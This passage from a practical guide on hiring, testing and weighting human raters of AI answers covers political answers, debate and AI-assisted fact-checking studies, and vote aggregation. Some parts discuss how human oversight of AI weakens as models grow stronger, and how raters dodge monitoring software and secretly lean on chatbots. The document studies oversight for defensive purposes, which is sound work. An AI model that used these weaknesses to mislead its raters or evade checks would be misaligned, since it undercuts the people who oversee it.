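| Jain and colleagues, search results and quotations | 69.3% | 73.3% |
| Recchia and colleagues, suggested research questions | 74% | 73% |

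Half of Rahman's 68 judges held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptics. Debate beat consultancy by 15.2 percentage points among the mainstream judges and by 4.7 points among the sceptics, a difference small enough to be chance. Much of debate's advantage came from the harm consultants did when they argued for a false answer. Judges who had started out right then gave up the right answer about half the time.

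Carro and colleagues deliberately recruited about half their participants from people with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Even after the debate, their accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. But once it passed 50%, voting became useful, and the share of group votes that were right rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. Letting the groups discuss the question as well brought no further improvement.

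Five AI models answered the same questions with 85% to 93% accuracy before seeing any debate, when researchers had not told them to hold a particular belief. A developer that only wanted correct answers would have done better to ask one of these models. People would still be useful if they caught errors that the models missed.

Jain and colleagues looked for such errors. Their AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of all the sentences. On the 280 where its confidence was lowest, it was right on 60.5%, while the majority vote of unaided people was right on 71.3%. The researchers then showed raters different parts of the fact-checker's output for these 280 sentences. Seeing its reasoning and verdict together raised raters' accuracy to about 85% when the verdict was right, but misled them when it was wrong. Search results and quotations from web pages helped when the verdict was right and did no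 harm when it was wrong. A one-round debate made no difference, perhaps because raters ignored it. Using the majority vote of people who saw the quotations for the low-confidence sentences, and the AI's verdicts for the rest, raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

The raters' unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7% as they gained practice. After that, the quotations no longer helped, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. A developer may therefore gain more from keeping its raters long enough to improve than from building them an assistant.

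Recchia's second study shows that assistance can fail even when people have time and are paid to be right. Its 106 freelancers each researched 48 questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, spending about 20 minutes on each. All first saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and half also received a list of questions to look into, which did not help. Ten people who researched the questions without AI scored 73%, about the same as both groups. After their research, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, and a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. They may have found support for some of its claims and taken that as evidence for its conclusion.

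Raters of AI output usually read a fluent answer before they check anything. Jain and colleagues cite evidence that people rely less blindly on AI advice if they must first reach their own decision. A developer could try asking raters what the law says about soldiers at the border before showing them answer A.

Any success may also fade as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight tasks in which debate did best, but success on all four fell as the supervised model grew stronger, so a developer should repeat its own test with each new model.

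### Which raters to use

The best choice depends on the fault, so a developer should decide separately for each fault on its list, using its results on known-answer items:

- Use a crowd if individual raters are right well over half the time on that fault and their majority gets better as the developer adds raters. The answer should lie in the text or in common knowledge. On political items, the pool should include people from both sides.
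- Use an assisted crowd if unaided raters fall short but a document would settle the question, and the developer can show them the relevant passage. Assisted raters should beat both unaided raters and the assistant alone, and should do no worse than unaided raters when the assistant is wrong.
- Use specialists if most raters make the same mistake and evidence does not correct it, if only an insider would notice the fault, or if nobody has yet published the facts.

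Where a crowd and specialists would both work, cost can determine the choice. Matching a specialist who is right 85% of the time takes about 25 independent raters who are each right 60% of the time, but only five to seven who are each right 70% of the time. In the trial by Popov and colleagues, professional translators cost about seven and a half times as much per passage as fluent speakers. At that ratio, the crowd of 70% accurate raters would be slightly cheaper than the specialist, while the crowd of 60% accurate raters would cost more than three times as much. If the raters' errors are correlated, the crowd needs to be larger and may never match the specialist's accuracy.

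For the border prompt, a developer might use all three. A crowd can say whether an answer argues for sending in the army. The same raters can probably judge answer A's legal claim if they are given the text of the 1878 law. They are unlikely to notice that an answer leaves out earlier deployments. A specialist could therefore list the facts that a good answer should contain, and the crowd could check every answer against the list.

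## Recruiting specialist raters and verifying their skill

A developer that decides to hire specialists for political answers still has to choose among several professions, because each tends to catch different faults.

### Whom to hire for political content

The trained text coders in the table below are people who have practised labelling text by written rules, as the students in the BABE study of biased wording did.

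| Who | Faults they are likely to catch | Bias they may bring |
|---|---|---|
| Political scientists | Wrong accounts of how elections, parties and institutions work; claims that go beyond the research | Their field's usual politics; a habit of treating its current theories as settled |
| Historians | False dates and precedents; missing background | Their field's usual politics; a taste for long answers full of context |
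| Fact-checkers | False claims, altered quotations, misused statistics | Attention to checkable claims at the expense of framing |
| Regional specialists | Errors about a country's parties, laws and conflicts; local slogans and coded insults | Personal ties to one party, faction or ethnic group |
| Trained text coders | Loaded terms, opinions stated as fact, unequal space for two sides | The taste of whoever wrote their rules |
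| Committed members of each side | Caricatures of their own side's case; insults and codes aimed at them | Blindness to their own side's slogans; suspicion of fair criticism |

A job title guarantees none of these abilities, so a developer should treat the table as a list of expectations to test. The partisans in the last row are useful for one narrow question. Someone who wants the army at the border is a poor judge of which answer is better overall, but can tell better than most political scientists whether an answer makes the case for deployment in terms its supporters would accept.

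Subject knowledge also helps raters find faults that an answer key would miss. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tests models that judge other models' answers to questions about images. To build it, the researchers recruited specialists in mathematics and in 30 college subjects to read answers that had reached the correct result. They threw out about 40% of these answers because the specialists found flaws in the reasoning.

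### Professional leanings and partisan judgment

In the United States, the academic fields in the table lean heavily Democratic. Langbert (2018), in *Homogenous*, looked up the voter registration of professors at 51 leading liberal arts colleges and found about 8 Democrats for every Republican in political science and about 17 in history. If a developer picked ten of the historians registered with either party at random, it would have a 57% chance of getting no Republicans. The closest large profession to fact-checking is journalism. In a 2022 survey of American journalists by Willnat, Weaver and Wilhoit, about 36% called themselves Democrats, 3% Republicans and roughly half independents.

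Party membership doesn't show that a person's ratings are partisan. The best evidence on whether professional training keeps politics out of a judgment comes from law. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) gave politically charged problems about the meaning of statutes to 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. The public's answers followed their cultural values, but the judges' and lawyers' did not. The students were only slightly less biased than the public. When asked about climate change and the legalisation of marijuana, however, the judges split along the same lines as everyone else.

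If this holds for rating, an immigration lawyer of either party can probably be trusted on what the 1878 law allows, but may be no more neutral than a layperson on whether the whole answer is fair. The result for students gives developers reason to be cautious about counting graduate students as specialists. However, this is only one experiment in one profession, and historians or fact-checkers may have weaker or stronger habits of this kind than lawyers.

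Spinde and colleagues made a politically neutral viewpoint part of their definition of an expert for BABE, but they admit in a footnote that they cannot guarantee it. They assume that experts can set their politics aside "to a substantial extent". A developer can avoid relying on this assumption by recruiting raters from both political sides and comparing their ratings of the same answers. It should take legal advice before asking applicants how they vote, because European data-protection law treats political opinions as sensitive data.

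### The market for specialists in 2025–26

Most AI companies hire specialists through data firms, which recruit professionals and sell their work to developers. One of the largest is Mercor, whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Malone (2026) reports in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* that platforms like Mercor offer specialists $100 an hour or more. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to win Chinese AI developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

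For a 2026 report that Longreads featured, the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who do this work. Mercor told him that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Data firms were advertising for police sergeants, reporters and archivists, and one wanted experts in "North American early to mid-teen humor" who could explain its slang. Firms evidently treat knowledge of a community as expertise, and a developer could recruit people who understand coded political language in the same way.

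Dzieza describes how one writer was recruited. An AI interviewer questioned her about her résumé over a webcam. Weeks later the company sent an offer, and she had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software. She applied for dozens of jobs and got three. Automated interviews cost a firm almost nothing, so it has little reason to limit their number.

Pay varies widely. Yasunaga and colleagues offered their specialists $250 an hour through the data firm Surge AI. Mercor closed a video-tagging project for Meta that paid about 5,000 people $21 an hour, then invited them to do the same job for $16. Projects often stop without warning. Three class-action lawsuits accuse Mercor of wrongly treating workers as independent contractors. A spokesperson told Dzieza that the work is "project based" and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job.

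These conditions can damage the ratings as well as the raters. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed at Mercor said that time limits shrank and pay fell as projects went on. Some switched off the monitoring software and worked unpaid to meet their targets. The recorded times are then too short, so a developer that bases the next time limit on them will set it too low. Confidentiality agreements also prevent raters from telling a new client what they worked on or how well they did, so each firm has to test them from scratch.

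xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, employs many of its raters directly and made the most visible switch from generalists to specialists. In September 2025 it had its roughly 1,500 raters take skill tests overnight and then laid off at least 500 of them. Its email to staff, quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, explained that it no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions". xAI announced at the same time that it would expand its specialist team tenfold. The following Monday, managers told the remaining raters that the layoffs were over and promised a 10% raise, but the company then dismissed more people, according to Business Insider's *Inside xAI's tumultuous month*.

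The switch to specialists has not gone smoothly. xAI began recruiting accountants, scientists and comedians in January 2026 but had paused this hiring by June, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’* adds that the number of applicants had overwhelmed the personnel department. The team still included hundreds of experts when xAI put a Starlink engineer in charge of it a few days later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). None of this coverage compares the specialists' ratings with those of the people they replaced, so it shows what xAI expected from specialists but not whether they were better.

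Android Authority reported in late 2024 that Google's contractor had withdrawn the rule that let Gemini raters skip prompts outside their expertise. The contractor instead told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked the relevant knowledge. The basic Bradley–Terry formula does not include such notes, so they help only if somebody uses them.

### Training a small team

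A developer can also train its own specialists. BABE is a useful example because Spinde and colleagues published the costs. They hired only master's students with grades in the top 20%, from programmes taught in English. The students came from data science, computer science, psychology and intercultural communication, and none came from politics or journalism, so the researchers were paying for careful reading. The training would not have helped the students with answer A's legal claim.

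For the first three weeks of each student's work, the group met weekly to discuss the labels. Everyone handed in their labels before the meeting, so that they could not influence one another, and then had to explain them. The researchers dropped any label a student could not explain and discarded all of one annotator's work. They also rewrote the guidelines several times as problems came up. Labelling independently first is the part most worth copying, since extra raters add little when they make the same errors.

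The students earned €15 an hour, labelled about 40 sentences an hour and cost about €10,000 in total. Eight of them each labelled the same 1,700 sentences, and five each labelled another 2,000, which makes 23,600 labels. That is 590 hours of work, or €8,850, and meetings and discarded work probably account for the rest of the €10,000. One label cost about €0.38, so eight labels for one sentence cost about €3.

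Full answers to specialist questions are far more expensive to rate. At the pace of the specialists in *ExpertQA*, comparing two answers takes about 28 minutes and would cost about $46 at the $100 an hour that Malone reports. Having one specialist rate each of 10,000 comparisons would cost about $460,000 before the data firm's fee, so few developers would want to use specialists for prompts that a crowd can handle.

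Improving the instructions may be cheaper than hiring better raters. Yasunaga and colleagues found in pilot rounds that even their highly paid raters often disagreed. Some flagged doubtful points, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when the picture didn't show which. The researchers rewrote the instructions to ask for major errors only, explained what counted as major, and told raters to look for serious omissions too. The share of answers that all three raters judged the same way on correctness rose from 61% to 75%. Average agreement between two raters therefore rose from 74% to 83%, since one of the three pairs still matches when yes-or-no verdicts are split.

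Some of that gain may have come from making the task easier, since raters agree more when they no longer have to report subtle faults. Ignoring such faults suits a test of factual correctness, but in political answers they are often the important ones. A developer that tells raters to ignore everything minor could raise their agreement while leaving most of the slant unreported.

### Credentials and a work-sample test

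The developer checks credentials first because this is quick. It confirms a degree with the university or a licence with the professional register, and makes sure that the applicant is the person who will do the work. An interview, with a person or an AI, adds some evidence that the applicant can talk about the subject. Neither the credentials nor the interview shows that the applicant can find a fault in a fluent answer, so the developer next tests the applicant on the rating work itself.

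Suppose applicants judge 30 answers as faulty or sound, and pass if they get at least 24 right. The sum works as it did for a majority vote, with answers in place of raters. For someone who is right with probability p on each answer,

P(pass) = Σ C(30, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(30 − k), summed from k = 24 to k = 30

An applicant who is right 90% of the time has about a 97% chance of passing, while one who is right 60% of the time has about a 2% chance.

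This looks like an excellent test, but the result depends on who applies. If 2,000 people apply and only 100 of them have the 90% skill, about 97 skilled people pass. So do about 33 of the 1,900 others, and a quarter of the people who pass are unskilled. A stricter rule changes the numbers as follows:

| Rule | Skilled people who pass (of 100) | Unskilled people who pass (of 1,900) | Unskilled share of those who pass |
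|---|---|---|---|
| At least 24 of 30 | 97 | 33 | 25% |
| At least 25 of 30 | 93 | 11 | 10% |
| At least 26 of 30 | 82 | 3 | 3% |
| At least 24 of 30, on two different tests | 95 | fewer than 1 | under 1% |

The second test is the best of these options. It keeps more of the skilled people than a pass mark of 26 does and removes nearly all the unskilled ones. Only the 130 people who passed the first test have to take it.

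Some applicants fall between skilled and unskilled. Someone who is right 75% of the time has about a 35% chance of passing on a single attempt, and the developer has to decide whether that level of skill is good enough. Retakes also weaken the test. If everyone may try three times with fresh questions, about 96 unskilled applicants pass, almost as many as the skilled ones. Firms that recruit constantly for many similar projects may be allowing retakes without noticing.

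A single total can also hide the failing that matters most, which is missing faulty answers. If only three of the 30 answers are faulty, an applicant who flags nothing scores 27 and passes. With 15 faulty and 15 sound answers, an applicant who flags every faulty answer and six of the sound ones scores exactly 24. The developer should therefore include plenty of both faulty and sound answers, and set a minimum hit rate and a maximum false-alarm rate. The faulty answers should contain the kind of fault the applicant would be hired to catch, because a historian who misses loaded terms may still be the right person to list missing facts.

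### Hidden items in daily work

After hiring, the developer can keep testing its specialists with hidden known-answer items, but the results accumulate slowly. A specialist who spends 14 minutes on each answer gets through about 170 in a 40-hour week. If one in 20 is a hidden test, the developer collects fewer than nine results a week and needs three and a half weeks to reach 30.

Good raters will sometimes fail by bad luck. If the developer applies the 24-out-of-30 rule every month, a rater who is right 90% of the time has about a 27% chance of failing at least once in a year. With automatic dismissal, the developer would lose more than a quarter of its best raters. A failed month should instead lead to another test and a conversation, which may reveal that the answer key was wrong. The developer can also use the scores to help decide how much weight to give each rater's labels.

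### Raters who contradict themselves

Known-answer items don't work for questions of value, but the developer can still show a rater the same item twice, some weeks apart, and see whether the rating changes. Ghafouri and colleagues did something similar with existing data, searching PRISM and another dataset, PluriHarms, for cases where one person had rated two nearly identical items. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. A difference of at least 15 points counted as inconsistent.

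By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. One PRISM rater scored a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to the same request in different words.

Inconsistency was widespread among raters, not limited to a few careless people. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs and the median PluriHarms rater on 37%. (The overall PRISM rate was only 20%, so some consistent raters must have supplied a large share of the pairs.) Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency between PluriHarms raters, so a developer has to measure consistency on repeated items rather than screen raters with a questionnaire.

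How a developer should respond to inconsistent ratings depends on their cause. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 cases of inconsistent ratings in PRISM where both the prompt and the answer were identical. They attributed 25 to people having no real preference to report, 14 to preferences made up on the spot, and four to misreading or confusion about the task. They treated the remaining case as a real but unsettled opinion. All the inconsistent ratings of greetings and other generic text fell into the first group, while those of value-laden text were mostly preferences made up on the spot. A rater who is inconsistent about a greeting is probably not paying attention, but one who wavers over whether a neutral political answer is balanced or evasive may need a clearer question.

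Removing the least consistent PluriHarms raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Removing raters at random would also have changed some close verdicts, so inconsistency doesn't account for all of these changes. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the other half. Dropping the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, though Ghafouri and colleagues' abstract gives the shift as 13.19.

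Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence that inconsistent raters are biased towards leniency. The scale may explain part of the gap, because someone who gives nearly every prompt a score of 95 or more has less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale. A filter for consistency would then favour the harshest raters, whether or not they were right. The researchers leave open whether filtering or reweighting would produce a better reward model.

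Consistency also does not guarantee validity, as they point out. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will consistently rate the wrong thing. A partisan who calls every criticism of one party unfair will pass any test based on repeated items, while a thoughtful moderate may fail it. For political content, the developer could also show raters the same answer with the parties swapped and the facts adjusted to fit. If a rater's verdict changes with the party, that reveals a problem that identical repeats would miss. Repeated items are most useful for spotting people whose ratings carry little information, but the developer still needs known-answer items to find out who is right.

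### Raters who use AI

A rater who passes off a chatbot's judgment as their own defeats the purpose of hiring a person. If the chatbot misses answer A's false legal claim, the rater will too, and the developer will think a human has checked it. This is why OpenAI and the data firms forbid the practice.

Veselovsky and colleagues, in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), estimated that about 30% of crowd workers used a language model for a summarising task when nobody had told them not to. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half. Chatbots are now much better and more widely used, so the temptation has probably grown.

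AI use also undermines the entry test. Suppose 10% of the 1,900 unskilled applicants secretly consult a model that is right 90% of the time. About 185 of these 190 pass, along with 29 of the other unskilled applicants, and more than two thirds of everyone who passes is unskilled. Using two tests doesn't help, because the model passes both. At least one of the tests should therefore be live, with the applicant sharing a screen and talking through an unfamiliar answer.

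Software that detects AI text is of limited use for ratings. It can examine only written reasons, because a choice between answer A and answer B has no writing style to analyse. Even if a detector wrongly flags only 1% of human-written reasons, a rater who writes 100 of them has a 63% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. Monitoring software is also limited, because raters can switch it off.

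The developer can learn more about whether a rater relies on a chatbot by using answers that popular chatbots judge wrongly. Suppose it hides 20 of these among the rater's normal items, and honest specialists make the same mistake as the chatbots on about four. A rater who makes the same mistake on 15 is almost certainly relying on a chatbot or another source with the same errors. Such items become harder to find as models improve, and the developer has to replace them with every new generation of models.

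Tight deadlines make the problem worse. Dzieza describes a retail expert whose job was to write requests that a model would fail. The target time for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. The expert turned off the monitoring software, asked two chatbots how to make them fail, and had a third rewrite the result to look more human. The client might have gotten the human judgment it wanted if it had kept paying for eight hours per task. A developer that lets raters use AI for some tasks, such as finding the text of a statute, should supply the tool so that it can see which ratings the tool influenced.

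## Combining and weighting ratings when raters disagree

Raters who have passed every test still disagree about some answers, and the developer has to combine their verdicts into a label. Suppose five raters judge answer A, which wrongly says that federal law bars soldiers from the border. Three flag it and two pass it. Either rater who passed it may have skimmed the answer, not known the law, thought the instructions covered only tone, or seen nothing wrong with a model repeating a user's word "invasion". Giving more weight to reliable raters helps with skimming and often with gaps in knowledge. It does little about unclear instructions, and if the disagreement is over "invasion", it would let whoever designed the weights settle a political dispute. The developer therefore needs to know why its raters disagree before it gives any of them extra weight.

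### Finding out why raters disagree

A team can run the following tests on a sample of disputed items. It doesn't have to diagnose every one.

| Possible cause | Test | What points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Show the rater the same item again some weeks later | The rater's own verdict changes |
| Missing knowledge | Show everyone the relevant document, such as the text of the 1878 law | Raters who disagreed now agree |
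| Ambiguous text or instructions | Ask what each rater took the disputed words to mean, then clarify the rule | Raters were answering different questions |
| Different values | Ask for reasons | Raters accept the same facts and the same reading but draw the line in different places |

Reasons can also expose carelessness. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled pairs of sentences and explained each label. They later judged all the explanations, including their own. A label counted as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer accepted any of their own reasons for it. This method catches slips but not sincere mistakes, because a rater who believes that the law bars soldiers will stand by that reason.

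Discussion can help raters find mistakes and resolve disagreements. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled texts separately, then discussed the items on which they differed and reached complete agreement in nearly all cases. About 69% of the label changes were towards finding a contradiction, which suggests that one expert had overlooked it. But raters can also reach agreement because one is more confident or more senior, so the developer should keep the original labels.

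The developer has to supply knowledge to find out whether raters lack it. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) uses raters to find possible errors in medical answers, and an adjudicator then decides whether each error is real. In one version the adjudicator is a medical expert who relies on professional judgment, and in the other the adjudicator compares the passage with authoritative published sources. The second version suits answer A's legal claim. A hint from a chatbot is a poorer test. In *Closing the Loop* (2023), people who judged whether social media posts were advertisements agreed more when they saw explanations of the posts, but they also called more of the posts advertisements, so the explanations may have informed them or only pushed them all the same way.

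Ambiguous instructions are best caught before the main work begins. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a pilot in which annotators labeled about 50 items, after which the researchers answered their questions and rewrote the guidelines. Afterwards, the five annotators each chose a different label on only about 1% of items, which the researchers take as evidence that the guidelines were no longer the problem. This evidence is weak, because five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ only about 4% of the time.

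Highlighting gives better evidence. In HateXplain, a set of social media posts, annotators chose a label such as "hateful" or "offensive" and marked the words that justified it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared those marks on posts near the boundary between the two labels. The overlap averaged 0.586 for annotators who chose different labels and 0.568 for those who chose the same one, on a scale where 1 means identical marks. The annotators who disagreed had evidently noticed the same words but drawn the line between "hateful" and "offensive" in different places. That could reflect different values or just a vague definition of "hateful", so the developer should still check its instructions.

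Raters often disagree less than they first appear to. For *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators answered several questions about toxic comments and then sorted their own disagreements by cause. Their original answers were identical on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected slips and set aside answers that differed but were both right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Only 0% to 9% of cases were conflicts in which one annotator rejected another's interpretation outright.

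### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Specialists can disagree even after training on a shared scale. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four language models had written to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and the severity of possible harm. They first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and practising on examples, then worked alone without knowing which model had written each answer.

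The main measure was the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

ICC = V_answers / (V_answers + V_raters + V_rest)

V is variance, a measure of spread. V_answers is the spread in quality between answers, V_raters is the spread from some raters being stricter than others, and V_rest is the spread from everything else, such as raters preferring different answers. If all raters gave identical scores, the ICC would be 1. Researchers conventionally call an ICC below 0.40 poor. The ICCs for the eight qualities ranged from 0.09, for how clearly an answer set out an AI's limits, to 0.30, for active listening. Averages of all three psychiatrists' scores were more reliable, with ICCs of 0.22 to 0.56, but these were still below the 0.60 that counts as good.

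The psychiatrists disagreed most on some of the most dangerous topics. Their scores differed from their shared mean by an average of 0.60 points on answers about suicidal thoughts and 0.57 on self-harm, compared with 0.46 on attention-deficit disorder. Jafari and colleagues write in their abstract that suicide and self-harm produced more divergence than any other category, but their table shows as much divergence on hallucinations as on suicide.

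In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different clinical outlooks. Psychiatrist A first considered whether an answer could hurt someone, and gave the highest scores, averaging 4.19. B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and averaged 3.76. C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, and averaged 3.64. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these outlooks are coherent philosophies, that an average of the three psychiatrists' scores represents nobody's judgment, and that further discussion would not resolve the differences.

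The scores support this account only in part. The raters disagreed most sharply about an AI's limits, where C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. C wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, whereas A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help. The scale allowed both readings, because its description of a 2 begins with "No disclaimer" and its description of a 4 requires both a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care. An answer that recommends care but doesn't mention that it comes from an AI fits neither description. One more sentence in the instructions could have settled how to score such answers, but someone would have had to choose the rule.

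Some of the poor agreement comes from differences in how strictly raters score. These matter less in training on preference comparisons, since a rater who scores everything a point lower than a colleague will still choose the same winner from each pair. The ICC also falls when the answers are of similar quality, because V_answers shrinks. The ICC for all eight qualities together is 0.27, which sounds much more alarming than a typical gap of half a point from the mean.

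The description of C also relies on a harm scale that is reported inconsistently. The printed scale runs from 1 (most harmful) to 5 (harmless), but the discussion of the results treats high scores as signs of more harm. C gave the highest scores. If C followed the printed scale, C thought the answers were safer than the others did, which contradicts the claim that C saw them as more harmful and less helpful.

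Three raters are enough to show that certified specialists with shared training and a detailed scale can disagree this much, so a developer can't assume that hiring specialists will produce agreement. But the sample is too small to show how common each outlook is among psychiatrists, and because only one psychiatrist held each outlook, its effect can't be separated from that of personality. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so we don't know how often they would have disagreed with themselves. The interviews came after the ratings, and Wu's experiment with swapped answers showed that people can give fluent reasons for choices they never made, so the reasons the psychiatrists gave may not be the ones behind their ratings.

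### Weights for questions with a correct answer

Where a correct answer exists, probability theory says how much each vote should count. Suppose that an answer is equally likely to be faulty or sound, and that a rater is right with probability p either way. The rater flags it with probability p if it is faulty and 1 − p if it is sound. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that the answer is faulty by p / (1 − p), and a verdict of "sound" divides them by the same amount. If the raters' errors are independent, the developer can multiply these factors together. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote gets the weight

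weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The developer adds the weights on each side and picks the side with the larger total. A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of 0. One who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20.

A specialist who is right 90% of the time therefore outweighs five crowd raters who are each right 60% of the time, since the crowd raters' weights add up to only 2.03. Six such raters outweigh the specialist, with a total of 2.43. The specialist has a 54% chance of being right against five crowd raters and a 44% chance against six, so a developer should treat both decisions as doubtful.

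The formula assumes that raters make both kinds of mistake equally often, which is rarely true. If a rater has hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, a flag should have a weight of ln(h / f) and a pass, meaning no flag, a weight of ln((1 − h) / (1 − f)). In the invented example from the test of current raters, the weaker pool has a hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, while the better pool has rates of 75% and 10%. A flag from a rater in the better pool has a weight of 2.01, but a pass from a rater in the weaker pool has a weight of only −0.29, because raters in that pool miss most faults. Eight raters from the weaker pool would have to pass an answer to cancel one flag from the better pool.

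The sum also depends on the odds that an answer is faulty before anyone rates it. If only one answer in ten is faulty, as in that test, the sum starts at ln(0.1 / 0.9), or −2.20. This low rate of faulty answers is why fewer than half of the better pool's flags were right.

Independence is the more dangerous assumption. With the error correlation of 0.2 from the earlier example, a crowd of any size counts as at most five independent raters. Its total weight could never exceed 2.03, so the specialist's rating would always outweigh the crowd's. A developer that added up the weights of 50 such raters would get 20 and be almost certain of a verdict that deserved little confidence.

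Changing the weights can't make raters' errors independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences related to each other, using the majority verdict of 100 people as the answer key. On the main dataset, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Weighting the models by accuracy, and more elaborate methods, closed at most 11% of this gap on any dataset, even when the methods could use the correct answers. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, so no positive weights could have produced the right verdict on those items. Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not share. Kohli studied models, but people who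 share an error pose the same problem.

### Estimating reliability from the ratings themselves

A developer often doesn't know how accurate its raters are. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates both the correct labels and each rater's reliability. It starts with provisional labels, often from a majority vote, and measures how often each rater agrees with them. It then uses these agreement rates to weight the votes and produce new labels, and repeats the two steps until the results stop changing.

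In this invented example, two specialists and three crowd raters judge eight answers as faulty (F) or sound (S). Answers 1 to 4 are faulty, but the method doesn't use this information.

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Agrees with majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | F | F | F | F | S | S | S | S | 7 of 8 |
| Specialist 2 | F | F | F | F | S | S | S | S | 7 of 8 |
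| Crowd rater 1 | S | F | F | S | F | S | S | S | 6 of 8 |
| Crowd rater 2 | F | S | F | S | S | F | S | S | 6 of 8 |
| Crowd rater 3 | F | F | S | S | S | S | F | S | 6 of 8 |
| Majority | F | F | F | **S** | S | S | S | S | |

The majority is wrong only about answer 4. To stop anyone's estimated accuracy from reaching 0% or 100%, the developer adds one imaginary agreement and one imaginary disagreement to each rater's record. Each specialist's estimated accuracy is then 80%, and each crowd rater's is 70%. The log-odds weights are 1.39 for each specialist and 0.85 for each crowd rater. On answer 4, the specialists' weights add up to 2.77 and the crowd raters' to 2.54, so the label changes to faulty.

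That change improves the specialists' record. In the next round they score 90% and the crowd raters 60%, and the estimated probability that answer 4 is faulty rises from 56% to 96%. The method finds the right label here without anyone checking a fact, because the crowd raters mostly make different mistakes and the people who agree with everyone else most often are therefore the ones who know the answers. This is an advantage over majority voting. *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing* (2019) points out that majority voting often fails when a few experts face many people who are guessing.

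The example uses a simple form of the method, with one accuracy figure per rater. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) also describes this special case. The full method estimates how often each rater gives each possible label for each true label, so it can identify raters who flag too much. It also estimates how common each label is, and carries probabilities instead of firm labels from round to round.

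Huang, Zong and colleagues applied the full method to preference comparisons in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (July 2026). The three labels were a win for the first answer, a win for the second and a tie. On MultiPref, which has 227 raters, estimated reliability averaged 0.646, compared with about 0.33 for guessing among three labels. Some raters scored below 0.4, mostly because they had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. The method classed 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote, and Huang and colleagues left the ties out of training.

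In one experiment, a small model trained on the new labels beat a reference model's answers 37.5% of the time in a comparison that corrects for length, up from 35.6% with ordinary labels. Adding weights to the training loss brought a further small gain. But win rates on general chatbot questions don't show that the recovered preferences are correct. On the second dataset, HelpSteer2, the researchers had no record of who gave which rating, so they treated each position in the list of ratings as if it were a person. The result still improved, so the gain may not have come entirely from identifying reliable people.

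### When the specialist is right and the crowd agrees on an error

Huang and colleagues suggest that some raters are more reliable because they have expertise, but the method measures only which raters agree with each other, not their expertise.

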